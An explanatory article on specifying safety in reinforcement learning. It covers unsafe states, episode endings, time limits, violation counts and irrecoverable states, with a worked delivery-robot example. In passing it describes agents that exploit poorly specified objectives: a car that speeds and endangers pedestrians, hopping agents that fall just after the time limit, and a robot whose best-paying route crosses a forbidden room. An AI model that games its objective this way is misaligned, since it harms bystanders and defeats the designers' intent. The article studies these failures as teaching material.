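# Unsafe states and unsafe episodes in reinforcement learning: how safety is specified

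## Markov decision processes, episodes and safety requirements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent acts on its surroundings, the environment, and after each step receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the step went. Over many attempts, it learns to choose actions that bring more total reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents to play Go and StarCraft, control robots and drive simulated cars, and they now also use it to train language models.

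Safety in reinforcement learning concerns what an agent must not do or cause while pursuing its task. For example, a car must not hit a pedestrian, and the pressure in a chemical plant must not exceed a certain limit. These requirements are first stated in words. To train an agent to respect them, or to count how often it violates them, someone has to turn them into conditions that a computer can check on the situations the agent encounters and on its complete runs. Nearly all of this work models the problem as a Markov decision process.

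### States, actions and transitions

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes an environment that changes in steps. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ, the agent picks an action aₜ, and the environment moves to a next state sₜ₊₁, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance. Van Roy (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 01*, specifies an MDP by its set of possible states S, its set of possible actions A, and its transition probabilities P. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.

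One of Van Roy's examples is a queue at a service station, where the state is the number of people waiting. At each step, a new customer arrives with probability q, and the station serves a waiting customer with probability p, which is higher in its fast mode than in its slow mode. If somebody is waiting, the queue gets shorter by one with probability (1 − q)p, gets longer by one with probability q(1 − p), and otherwise keeps its length. For example, with q = 0.3 and p = 0.8, it shrinks 56 percent of the time, grows 6 percent of the time and stays the same 38 percent of the time. Nothing in this description marks a long queue as bad. The MDP so far is a hypothesis about how the environment behaves, and Van Roy introduces an objective only later, when he asks which actions to recommend.

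In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, describe this Markov property as independence from the path of earlier states, actions and rewards that led to the current state. In practice, the designer must include enough information in the state for the property to hold. For example, a mobile robot's state must include its speed as well as its position, because a robot at rest and a robot at full speed in the same spot have different futures.

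What else the state has to contain depends on what people want to measure. Van Roy models a vehicle that chases a moving target along a line, using two versions of the state. One contains the vehicle's speed and both positions, and the other contains the speed and only the gap between the positions. The smaller state is enough if the objective depends on the gap alone, but not if it also depends on where the two objects are. The same is true of safety: if there is a cliff edge somewhere on the line, the gap is not enough to determine whether the vehicle has gone over it.

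Real agents often observe only part of the state. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, so an image of a door could come from many different places. Models with such incomplete observations are called partially observable MDPs. A plain MDP assumes that the agent observes the state itself.

The agent's policy, usually written π, is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A policy can be deterministic, with one fixed action per state. For example, the agent might run the fast mode whenever more than ten people are waiting and the slow mode otherwise. A policy can also choose actions partly at random.

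An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, together with the rewards along the way. If the reward follows from the transition, the probability of a trajectory τ is a product:

p(τ) = p₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

where p₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The factors alternate between the agent and the environment. Training changes only the π factors. An agent can therefore make a bad trajectory rarer by choosing differently, but it cannot change the odds that follow a given choice.

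MDPs are very general. Van Roy even models a conversation as an MDP in which the agent's messages are the actions, the other party's replies are the source of randomness, and the state is the internal state of a language model that has processed the dialogue so far.

### Rewards, returns and values

An objective enters through the reward function, which assigns a number rₜ to each step according to the state, the action and, in many versions, the next state. The agent's aim is to collect as much as possible over time, and the return is the total:

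G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, serves two purposes, as *Reinforcement Learning* explains. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the sum remains finite even if the interaction never ends. Discounting also gives early rewards more weight than late ones, which encourages the agent to finish tasks quickly. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

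One can also interpret γ as assuming that the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. If a step takes a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. A collision ten seconds from now, a hundred steps away, then enters the sum with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or roughly 0.006, which is small for such a serious event. When the interaction is sure to end, one can set γ = 1, which makes the return the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

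Because chance plays a part, the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. The value function averages over them. V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes action a first, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows π from then on. The two are linked:

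Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γV^π(s₁) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

The Q-value of an action is the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Q-learning, a widely used family of algorithms, uses experience to estimate the Q-values of the best possible policy. In each state, the trained agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value.

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that reads a running agent's Q-values and tries to predict safety violations from them. The paper treats Q-values as evidence about the agent's decisions, which is reasonable because the agent uses them to choose actions. But a Q-value is an average return, so an action that always returns 5 has the same Q-value as one that returns 10 half the time and 0 the other half. An agent that compares expected returns has no reason to prefer either.

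### Episodes and how they end

Some tasks divide into separate attempts, such as games, trips or conversations with a chatbot. Researchers call these tasks episodic and each attempt an episode. When an episode ends, the environment returns to a starting state and the next episode begins. Continuing tasks have no such breaks. For example, a controller that keeps a factory process stable may run for years. For continuing tasks, designers use a discounted return or the average reward per step as the objective.

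Zolfagharian and colleagues define an episode as a finite sequence of state–action pairs, and its end state as a state in which the agent cannot take any further action. All other states in the episode are intermediate states. An episode can end because the agent reached its goal, because it failed, or for a reason that is neither good nor bad.

To treat episodic and continuing tasks with the same formulas, theorists turn the end of an episode into an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and always gives a reward of 0. An episode with rewards 1, 1, 1 then becomes the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, … with the same return of 3. Geibel and Wysotzki have the agent execute a "dummy action" in the absorbing state. When an episode is defined as a list of state–action pairs, this also gives the end state an action to be paired with, although the agent has no real action left to take.

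Often an episode stops only because it reaches a time limit set by the experimenter. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. An episode terminates when its state gives a reason to stop, such as the agent's success or failure. It is truncated when it reaches the time limit but could have continued. The older library on which Gymnasium is based did not clearly separate the two. Newer software, including *Jaxnasium* (2026), reports them separately.

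The distinction between termination and truncation changes what agents learn. After a termination, the agent can receive no more reward, so the learning algorithm sets the value of what follows to 0. After a truncation, the algorithm uses an estimate of the reward the agent would still have received. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line after the last lap terminates the episode, the agent's objective does not penalize driving that would lead to a crash just beyond the line, because the episode ends before the crash. If the end of the race is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is somewhat slower but safer.

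*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains when each treatment of time limits is right. If the time limit belongs to the task, the state has to include the time remaining. Otherwise the Markov property fails, because two situations that look identical have different futures if one has a minute left and the other a second. In the paper's smallest example, an agent in state A can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, where each further step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends after a fixed number of steps. The best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. An agent that can tell how much time is left learns this plan, but without that information the best it can do in an episode longer than one step is to stay in A.

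The researchers saw the same thing in Hopper, a standard simulation of a hopping robot. Agents that were given the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward just before the end to gain a little distance, a "photo finish" that would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued. When the researchers instead treated the time limit as an interruption of an open-ended task, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The photo finish matters more for safety, because the fall would have happened after the episode ended and no check of that episode's states would have found it.

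### Requirements in words and formal specifications

A safety requirement describes in words what must not happen, or what must happen to prevent harm. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example that an autonomous vehicle must detect and avoid obstacles. A safety specification is the formal version of such requirements. It can be a set of states the agent must avoid, a cost function (a signal, separate from the reward, that penalizes violations), a rule on whole trajectories, or a limit on a probability.

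Turning a safety requirement into a set of unsafe states can involve several decisions. Suppose a robot must not hit a person, and the state contains the distance d between the robot's body and the nearest person, and the robot's speed v. The shortest specification is the set of all states with d = 0, but this includes somebody leaning against a parked robot, which few people would describe as the robot hitting a person. Adding the condition v > 0 excludes the parked robot, but it can also exclude real collisions. An MDP moves in discrete steps, so a robot that runs into somebody and stops within one step appears in the next state with d = 0 and v = 0, exactly like the parked one. To tell the two cases apart, the engineer has to add the previous speed to the state or write a rule that uses two consecutive states.

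Many safety requirements concern order and timing. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing robots and household agents that run on large pretrained models, translates requirements from ordinary language into temporal logic, a family of formal languages with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It sorts them into three types: state invariants, which must hold at every moment, such as "never touch a person"; temporal dependencies, which concern order, such as "do not enter the lift before the doors are fully open"; and timing constraints, such as "clear the crossing within ten seconds". A computer can check each requirement against a recorded trajectory without human judgement, once its terms are precisely defined.

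Safety engineers treat the translation as a separate stage of work. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a procedure for rewriting the safety requirements for the whole system in a form that lets engineers build the learning component correctly. One benefit is that they learn early which requirements would be hard to encode in a reward function. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents built on language models, likewise puts specification at the start of the pipeline. In its main formal variant, specification turns a requirement in human language into a formula, and the methods that verify an agent's behaviour take that formula as given.

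An error in the formula carries through to everything that follows, and the requirements behind it are rarely well organized. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck", in which requirements for physical systems with learned components are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports, expert knowledge and unwritten expectations. The paper proposes using language models to draft candidate specifications, then testing these against evidence and with formal consistency checks and human review. It leaves open how to detect and settle conflicts between requirements from different sources.

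### Why the task reward does not settle what is off limits

Separate safety requirements might be unnecessary if the agent's reward function is good enough, since such a function should lead to good behaviour.

People usually write the reward function to describe the task, so it can leave out safety. Zolfagharian and colleagues mention a self-driving car that learns to drive fast because it receives more reward for reaching its destination sooner, while it breaks traffic rules and endangers pedestrians. The car does well by the measure it was trained on, because its reward function covers arrival and has no term for pedestrians. In the researchers' formal definition, rewards run from 0 up to some maximum, so a car that hits someone scores no lower on that step than a car that stands still.

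The reward hypothesis, a common working assumption in reinforcement learning, holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. On this view, the designer of the car simply left pedestrians out of the reward and should add them.

A reinforcement learning agent compares behaviours by their return, which is a single number, so a large enough gain in one place can always offset a loss in another. A prohibition rules out a behaviour however much reward it would earn. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The return corresponds to the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate for the same number to reflect the harm of an explosion as well, for instance when human lives are at stake. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) argues that designers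 find it extremely hard to balance encouragement against penalties, and recommends separate constraints as a more natural way to express safety requirements. Much of the field now uses such constraints. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe maximising expected reward subject to safety constraints as a prevalent approach.

We therefore cannot infer the prohibitions from a reward written for the task, although a single reward might still be able to express both.

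### A delivery robot

For example, a robot might have to carry a parcel to a goal on the other side of a building. Its safety requirements, in words, are that it must not crash and must not enter one restricted room.

In the start state the robot has four actions: take the detour, take the ramp, go through the restricted room, or wait. The detour and the restricted room always lead to the goal, but the robot is forbidden to enter the room. The ramp leads to the goal with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 the robot loses its grip and enters a slide, from which every action, whether braking or steering, leads to a crash. If the robot waits, it stays where it is until its battery is flat, and nobody is harmed. The end states are the goal, the crash and the flat battery.

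The robot earns a reward only on the step into the goal. The reward is 6 if it took the detour, 10 if it took the ramp and 9.5 if it went through the restricted room. A crash carries no penalty. There is no discounting (γ = 1), so the return of an episode is the reward for the delivery, or 0 if there is no delivery.

Only the ramp has a random outcome, and its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The robot's actions after the first don't change the outcome, so the expected return of each of the four choices is also its Q-value in the start state.

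| Choice in the start state | Possible episodes | Return | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | start, detour, goal | 6 | 6 |
| Ramp | start, ramp, goal (probability 0.9) | 10 | 9 |
| | start, ramp, slide, crash (probability 0.1) | 0 | |
| Restricted room | start, restricted room, goal | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Wait | start, flat battery | 0 | 0 |

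## Unsafe states and end states

The delivery robot's episodes can end at the goal, in a crash or with a flat battery, and only the crash breaks a safety requirement. Entering the restricted room also breaks a safety requirement but does not end the episode. Being unsafe and ending the episode are therefore separate properties of a state, although many benchmarks treat them as one.

Zolfagharian and colleagues define an unsafe state as one that violates at least one of the defined safety requirements, such as a state in which an autonomous vehicle collides with something. They add that such a state is "often an end state", one that allows no further action, and may lead to damage or harm, depending on the environment.

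Which states are unsafe depends on the list of requirements, not on the reward. If the list is empty, no state is unsafe, and each new requirement can add unsafe states but never remove any. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) used the older term "faulty state" and specified that such a state is faulty however much reward the agent has collected. They distinguished this from poor performance. A car that hits an obstacle has a "functional fault", while a car that drives along a highway at 25 miles per hour has only a "reward fault", because it earns less reward than a set threshold.

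The environment determines which states are end states, and in a simulator, the programmer makes that choice. For example, a simulated car that touches another car can stop permanently, or it can bounce off and drive on.

### The four combinations

The two properties can be combined in four ways, and the delivery robot's world contains all of them.

| | The episode ends | The episode continues |
|---|---|---|
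| Violates a requirement | crash | restricted room |
| Violates no requirement | goal, flat battery | start, detour, ramp, slide |

The word "often" allows for exceptions such as the restricted room. The robot violates a requirement by entering the room, then drives on and delivers the parcel. It ends in the same state as a robot that took the detour, so an inspector has to check the intermediate states to find the violation.

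The goal and the flat battery are both harmless end states, though only the goal is a success. A state is not dangerous just because it is final. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei discuss an approach that considers an agent safe if it never enters a state from which it cannot return. Taken literally, this would rule out delivering the parcel. They object that the approach rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

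The slide is in the same cell as the start, although a crash is certain from there. The slide itself violates no requirement, so it is not an unsafe state under this definition. States like this are called irrecoverable and need their own definition.

### Definitions in which every error is final

Geibel and Wysotzki's definitions always leave one of the four cells empty, because they make every unsafe state terminal. They call the dangerous or undesirable states error states and write Φ for the set of them. The agent's control ends as soon as it reaches one. A second set, Γ, contains the terminal states that are not errors. For the delivery robot, Φ contains the crash, and Γ contains the goal and the flat battery. The restricted room belongs to neither set, because the robot keeps driving after it enters.

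The states in Γ need not be goals. Geibel and Wysotzki compare their approach with an earlier one by Fulkerson, Littman and Keim, who defined safety as the probability of reaching a goal state. If every episode ends in either a goal or an error, this equals 1 minus the probability of an error. If episodes can also end harmlessly without reaching a goal, the two measures differ. A delivery robot that always waits never reaches its goal, so its safety is 0 by the earlier definition, even though it never hurts anyone or breaks a rule.

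*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) uses the same two sets but defines them in terms of damage. An error state ends the episode with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or something outside it, while a non-error terminal state ends the episode normally. This definition is narrower than one based on violating a requirement, since a robot can drive through a forbidden room without damaging anything. But the researchers interpret damage broadly. The errors in their four test tasks are car crashes, helicopter crashes, a pole losing its balance and a simulated company going bankrupt.

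The simplest way to make the restricted room fit these definitions is to end the episode when the robot enters the room. This turns the room into an error state, but it also changes the task, because a robot that goes in no longer delivers anything. Alternatively, the designer can add a flag to the state to record whether the robot has ever been in the room. The goal then splits into two states, one with the flag set and one without, and the designer puts the first in Φ and the second in Γ. The flat battery splits in the same way. Adding the flag doesn't change how the robot moves, but the violation only registers when the episode ends, and the flag doesn't show how many times the robot went in.

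### Cart-Pole, Mountain-Car and Highway

Researchers often reuse an existing simulated environment that already has rules for ending an episode. They then have to decide which endings count as violations.

Cart-Pole is one of the most widely used environments. A cart moves left or right along a track to keep a pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up. In the version that Zolfagharian and colleagues use, an episode ends when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre, when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, or after 200 steps.

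Zolfagharian and colleagues count only the first of these three endings as unsafe. In the 2022 paper, they explain that they regard an ending caused by the pole's angle as expected behaviour, and so as a normal execution, whereas a cart that passes the end of the track can cause damage. An episode with a high return can therefore be unsafe, for example if the cart balances the pole for 190 steps and then runs off the track. If the pole instead tips over after 20 steps in the middle of the track, the episode is safe but has a low return.

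*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same environment and counts the tilt as well. It takes its safety violations from the environments' standard termination criteria, so a pole that tilts past 12 degrees is a catastrophic failure. García and Fernández also treat a fallen pole as an error. Either choice can be reasonable, because letting the pole tip over is a violation if it stands for a load that could fall on someone, but not if it is only a balancing exercise. The failure counts in these papers therefore can't be compared without checking the criteria first. The agent in the 2022 paper kept the pole up for 124 of 200 steps on average, so many of its episodes ended early, and whether those episodes were unsafe depends on which endings the researchers meant to treat as unsafe.

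Zolfagharian and colleagues had to make a bigger change to Mountain-Car to study how to predict safety violations. In this task, a car in a valley has to reach a goal on the hill to the right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the goal, and the episode stops after 200 steps. In the standard version, the left edge is a wall and nothing can harm the car. In their version, crossing the left border also ends the episode, and they count this as unsafe because it could damage the car. They call the border an "irrecoverable unsafe state", but "irrecoverable" has a different meaning here than it does for the robot's slide, because the car has already committed the violation.

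The border is a sensible place for the danger, because the car gains momentum by backing up the left hill. Crossing it also needed a penalty, because otherwise ending the episode there would have been the car's best option. With a reward of −1 per step, a car that rolled over the border after 30 steps would have a return of about −30, while the trained agent in the monitoring paper by Zolfagharian and colleagues had an average return of −126. The researchers set the reward for crossing to −200, which is as bad as spending all 200 steps without reaching the goal.

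He and colleagues don't use this border. In their experiments, a Mountain-Car run fails if the car does not reach the goal within 200 steps, which Zolfagharian and colleagues treat as harmless. They also test Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing up to a target height and loses 1 point per step until it gets there. A return below −100 counts as a failure, meaning that the pendulum took more than about 100 steps. Acrobot produced about 1,184 safety failures per test run on average, the most of their five environments, compared with about 77 for Cart-Pole. He and colleagues call the Acrobot outcome "unsatisfactory", but they list these slow swings, which are reward faults in the 2022 paper's terms, in the same column as the falls of simulated walking robots.

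Highway, the third environment in the monitoring paper, is the easiest to classify. The agent drives on a three-lane road and can change lanes, accelerate, brake or do nothing. An episode ends when the car collides with another vehicle or after 30 steps. Only a collision is unsafe, so an episode is unsafe exactly when it ends early.

| Environment | The episode ends when | Unsafe for Zolfagharian and colleagues | Safety failure for He and colleagues |
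|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre, the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, or time runs out | the cart leaves the track | the cart leaves the track or the pole tilts too far |
| Mountain-Car | the car reaches the goal, crosses the left border (modified version only), or time runs out | the car crosses the left border | the car misses the goal within 200 steps |
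| Highway | the car collides, or time runs out | the car collides | not among their environments |

Other researchers can exactly reproduce violations that are taken directly from the termination rules. But the people who wrote those rules often had other purposes, such as saving computing time once a pole has fallen. The rules can be a first draft of a safety specification, though somebody still has to compare them with the requirements.

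### What is recorded after a violation

If a violation always ends the episode, each episode contains at most one, so the number of violations equals the number of unsafe episodes. This makes counting violations simple but loses information. In Highway, the record stops at the first collision, so a car that would have clipped one vehicle and stopped leaves the same record as a car that would have gone on to hit four more.

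The early ending also reduces the time in which anything else could go wrong. Suppose two agents in Highway both collide in half of their episodes, one always at step 2 and the other always at step 29. Over one episode with a collision and one without, the first agent drives 2 + 30 = 32 steps and the second 29 + 30 = 59. They collide equally often per episode, but the first collides almost twice as often per step. Anyone comparing them has to decide which rate matters.

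If the episode continues, violations can be counted. Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in November 2019 (*Safety Gym*, 2019), works this way. The agent controls a robot that has a task, such as reaching a goal or pushing a box, while avoiding certain things. According to Packt's *OpenAI releases Safety Gym for prioritizing safety exploration in reinforcement learning*, these include dangerous areas on the ground (called hazards), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

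Ray and colleagues, who built Safety Gym, specify the task with a reward function and safety with separate cost functions. According to the copy of the documentation hosted by Ecosyste.ms, every step returns a signal for whether the episode is done and, separately, a list of costs with its own entry for hazards. The robot can therefore drive through a hazard, receive a cost and continue its task. To compare training methods, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the average cost over all of training and so includes every violation the agent committed while learning.

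Counting violations requires deciding what one violation is. If the delivery robot takes five time steps to cross a hazard, it visits five unsafe states but enters the hazard only once. If the programmer halves the length of a time step, the same drive contains ten unsafe states but still one entry. The better count depends on how the harm occurs. Counting steps is appropriate if harm grows with exposure, as with heat or radiation, while counting entries is more appropriate if the harm comes from entering the hazard.

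Some specifications also measure how bad each violation is. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) gives each state a cost c(s) and calls the state unsafe if the cost is above a limit L. The size of the violation is

max(c(s) − L, 0)

and the total adds this up over every step of every episode. The maximum matters because it prevents good steps from making up for bad ones. Suppose a robot may drive at no more than 1 metre per second in a corridor, and its speeds on four consecutive steps are 0.5, 1.3, 1.5 and 0.6. The two fast steps exceed the limit by 0.3 and 0.5, so the total violation is 0.8. If one simply added up the differences from the limit, the slow steps would contribute −0.5 and −0.4, and the total would be −0.1, as though the robot had kept to the limit with room to spare.

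*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) also adds up violations without letting steps offset each other. It calls this total a "hard" violation, and the version that allows offsetting a "soft" one. The paper points out that an agent that doesn't know the costs in advance can't avoid every violation while it learns, so the total is useful for showing whether violations become rarer or smaller. It couldn't show this if every episode ended at the first violation and nobody recorded the violation's size.

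The same study can contain both kinds of violation. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) test their method on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the episode ends if the agent falls into a hole in the ice. In Poisoned Apple, the agent loses 1 point for collecting a poisoned apple, and the episode continues until it has collected all the safe ones. The agent could collect several poisoned apples in one episode, but in both worlds the researchers classify a trajectory as unsafe if it contains a single violation. A specification may therefore depend only on whether a violation occurred, even where violations can be counted.

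### Ending episodes early during training

Researchers sometimes end an episode at a violation, even though the real situation would continue, because this makes training easier. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general method in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. They start from a constrained MDP, in which the agent must maximise reward while keeping its total cost within a budget C. They then build an unconstrained MDP that keeps a running total of the costs. When the total exceeds C, the agent moves to an absorbing state and receives a fixed termination reward. With a budget of 0, the first violation ends the episode.

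The researchers prove that, if the termination reward is low enough, the best policy in this early-terminated MDP is also the best policy in the original constrained MDP. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, which don't account for constraints, can then find it. Their formal setting is deterministic, so each action has only one possible result.

The condition on the termination reward is needed because ending an episode early can either lower or raise the agent's return. In Cart-Pole, each further step earns reward, so ending early lowers the return. In Mountain-Car, each further step earns negative reward, so ending early without a penalty would raise the return. The delivery robot earns reward only at the goal. If the designer ended the episode at the door of the restricted room, the return from going in would fall from 9.5 to 0, and the robot's best choice would be the ramp, with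 an expected return of 9. The crash at the bottom of the ramp already ends the episode, so early termination doesn't lower the ramp's expected return.

One benefit of early termination is that the agent wastes less time exploring forbidden territory. Sun and colleagues measure this by the regret, the total reward that an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. For finite, deterministic problems in which the agent can't leave the forbidden region once it has entered, they show that the worst-case regret without early termination is at least

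|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1)

times as large as with it, where |S| is the number of states and |S_c| the number of forbidden ones. With 1,000 states, 400 of them forbidden, the ratio is 1,000/601, or about 1.66. The 400 forbidden states have in effect shrunk to a single one, the absorbing state, about which there is nothing to learn.

The drawback of ending the episode at an unsafe state is that the agent sees less of its surroundings. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts in the middle of a map with strips of lava and moves at random. If the lava has no effect, the agent's visits spread across the map. If the lava ends the episode, the agent rarely gets far from the start, so it learns little about areas farther away. They call this problem limited state visitation, and they add a component that helps the agent apply what it has learned in familiar states to new ones.

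They also apply early termination to tasks that allow the agent some violations. They describe Safety Gym as such a task, with a budget that limits how many times the agent may reach a certain type of state. In training, they treat the budget as 0 and end the episode the first time the agent reaches such a state. This worked well in most of the standard benchmarks they tried, but it can fail if the agent cannot complete the task without a violation. For example, if the only way to the goal led through the restricted room, every delivery attempt would end at the door, and the robot would never learn that there was a reward behind it.

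Sun and colleagues argue that an agent does not need to learn how to proceed after a violation, because an ideal policy never commits one. They compare this to people, who tend to stop immediately when they encounter danger. The argument is convincing for an ideal policy, but trained policies usually aren't ideal. A robot that clips a shelf in a real warehouse still has to brake, and if every training episode ended on contact, it has never practised what to do next. Researchers can at least find out how it behaves after contact by training with early termination and testing without it.

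### Time limits and outside observers

When an episode ends because of a time limit, that ending does not by itself show whether the episode was safe. In Cart-Pole, reaching the limit of 200 steps is the best possible result. In Mountain-Car, reaching the time limit means the car has failed at its task, and in Highway, it means the car drove for 30 steps without a collision. Zolfagharian and colleagues count none of these three endings as a violation.

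When episodes have a time limit, it also isn't always possible to identify an end state from the state alone, unless the state includes the remaining time. One episode may end at step 200 with the same cart position, speed and pole angle that another passes through at step 20. As the hopping robot example showed, an episode can also reach its time limit just before something goes wrong.

The exception is a requirement with a deadline, such as clearing a crossing within ten seconds, where running out of time can itself be a violation. The criterion that He and colleagues use for Mountain-Car would make sense with a deadline like that, for instance if the car were an ambulance. But the game has no such requirement, and its time limit only keeps episodes from running too long.

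People can end episodes too. A passenger may ask a self-driving car to stop, or an operator may take over a cooling system. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this with an outside observer who gradually loses patience. Each state and action has a cost, which the agent cannot see, and the observer adds up the costs over the episode. At step h, the episode ends with probability

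1 / (1 + e^−(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_h − b))

where b sets how patient the observer is. With b = 5, a passenger who has no complaints ends the ride with a probability of about 0.7 percent per step. After three uncomfortable moments with a cost of 1 each, the probability is about 12 percent, and after five it is 50 percent. Costs can also be negative, so a stretch of good driving can restore some of the passenger's patience.

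In this model, the last state before the ending may be harmless. The passenger might stop the car on an empty, straight road because of three sharp turns some minutes earlier. Marking the last state as unsafe would then misidentify the cause. Tennenholtz and colleagues instead estimate the cost of each state and action from many episodes, using both the steps where the passenger let the ride continue and those where it ended.

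### Labels on actions and transitions

Some specifications label actions instead of states. Anisimov and colleagues use a set of unsafe states to derive a label U(s, a) for each state and action. The label is 1 if taking action a in state s has any chance of leading to an unsafe state on the next step, and 0 otherwise. In Frozen Lake, stepping towards a hole from its edge is labelled 1. The researchers use these labels because engineers can often list forbidden combinations of state and action even when they don't know all the probabilities of the environment.

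If every action has only one possible result, it makes little difference whether the label is on the action or on the state it leads to. Sun and colleagues use this in their deterministic setting, where an action has a cost exactly when the next state is forbidden. The choice matters more when results depend on chance, because the same action can then lead to either a safe or an unsafe state. Anisimov and colleagues give an action that leads to a crash once in a million attempts the same label as one that always does, and they call their definition conservative for this reason.

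Other violations are events that happen between two states. In Poisoned Apple, the state is a grid that shows where the remaining apples are. Collecting a poisoned apple is a violation, but the resulting grid just has one apple fewer and is not dangerous in itself. A label on the whole transition (old state, action and new state) captures the violation directly. Labels on states also work if the designer adds a record of the last event to the state, just as a record of the previous speed distinguishes a robot that has just hit somebody from a parked one.

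Anisimov and colleagues label actions by looking one step ahead. In the delivery robot's start state, the labels mark only the choice of the restricted room. They do not mark the choice of the ramp, because being on the ramp violates nothing. From the ramp, the robot reaches either the goal or the slide, and neither is an unsafe state. The first labels on that route appear in the slide, where they mark every available action because all of them lead to the crash. By then, the robot can no longer avoid it. Anisimov and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every state with an unsafe action also has a safe one, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* assumes a safe action in every state.

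## States from which a violation can no longer be avoided

The delivery robot's slide is one example of a state from which a violation can no longer be avoided. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives another, in which two cars drive towards a pedestrian. The agent in each car can accelerate, brake or do nothing, but cannot steer. One car still has room to slow down. The other has not yet touched the pedestrian, but it is so close and so fast that it will hit him even if it brakes immediately.

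Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it eventually leads to one. They call both violations and irrecoverable states "unsafe". Their unsafe states would therefore include the slide, while those of Zolfagharian and colleagues would not.

Whether a car's state is irrecoverable depends on its speed as well as its position. A car that travels at speed v and brakes with deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 15 metres per second, with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 19 metres, so the state is irrecoverable if a pedestrian is 15 metres ahead. At 10 metres per second, the car needs only about 8 metres and could still stop in time.

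### Why engineers cannot simply list them

Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer can list the violations, such as a car driving on the wrong side of the road or a patient's blood glucose spiking. They do not ask the engineer to list the irrecoverable states, because that would require knowing the system's dynamics, meaning how it moves from each state under each action. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, likewise let the engineer specify the unsafe set. The dynamics then determine which of the remaining states are irrecoverable and which are safe, though the engineer may have to learn a lot about the dynamics to tell them apart.

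Tan and colleagues mention a car that travels fast on a slippery surface. If ice reduces the deceleration in the example to 1.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 15 metres per second grows to 75 metres. The car can then no longer stop for a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, as it could on a dry road, although the definition of a collision is the same. The available actions also matter, since a car that can swerve has fewer irrecoverable states than one that can only brake.

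The environment also gives no sign that the agent has entered such a state. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent receives a signal when it reaches an end state, but not when it enters a dead end, the paper's term for a state from which a bad ending is certain. The agent may enter a dead end long before it reaches that ending. A log of violations therefore records when a collision happened, but not when it became unavoidable.

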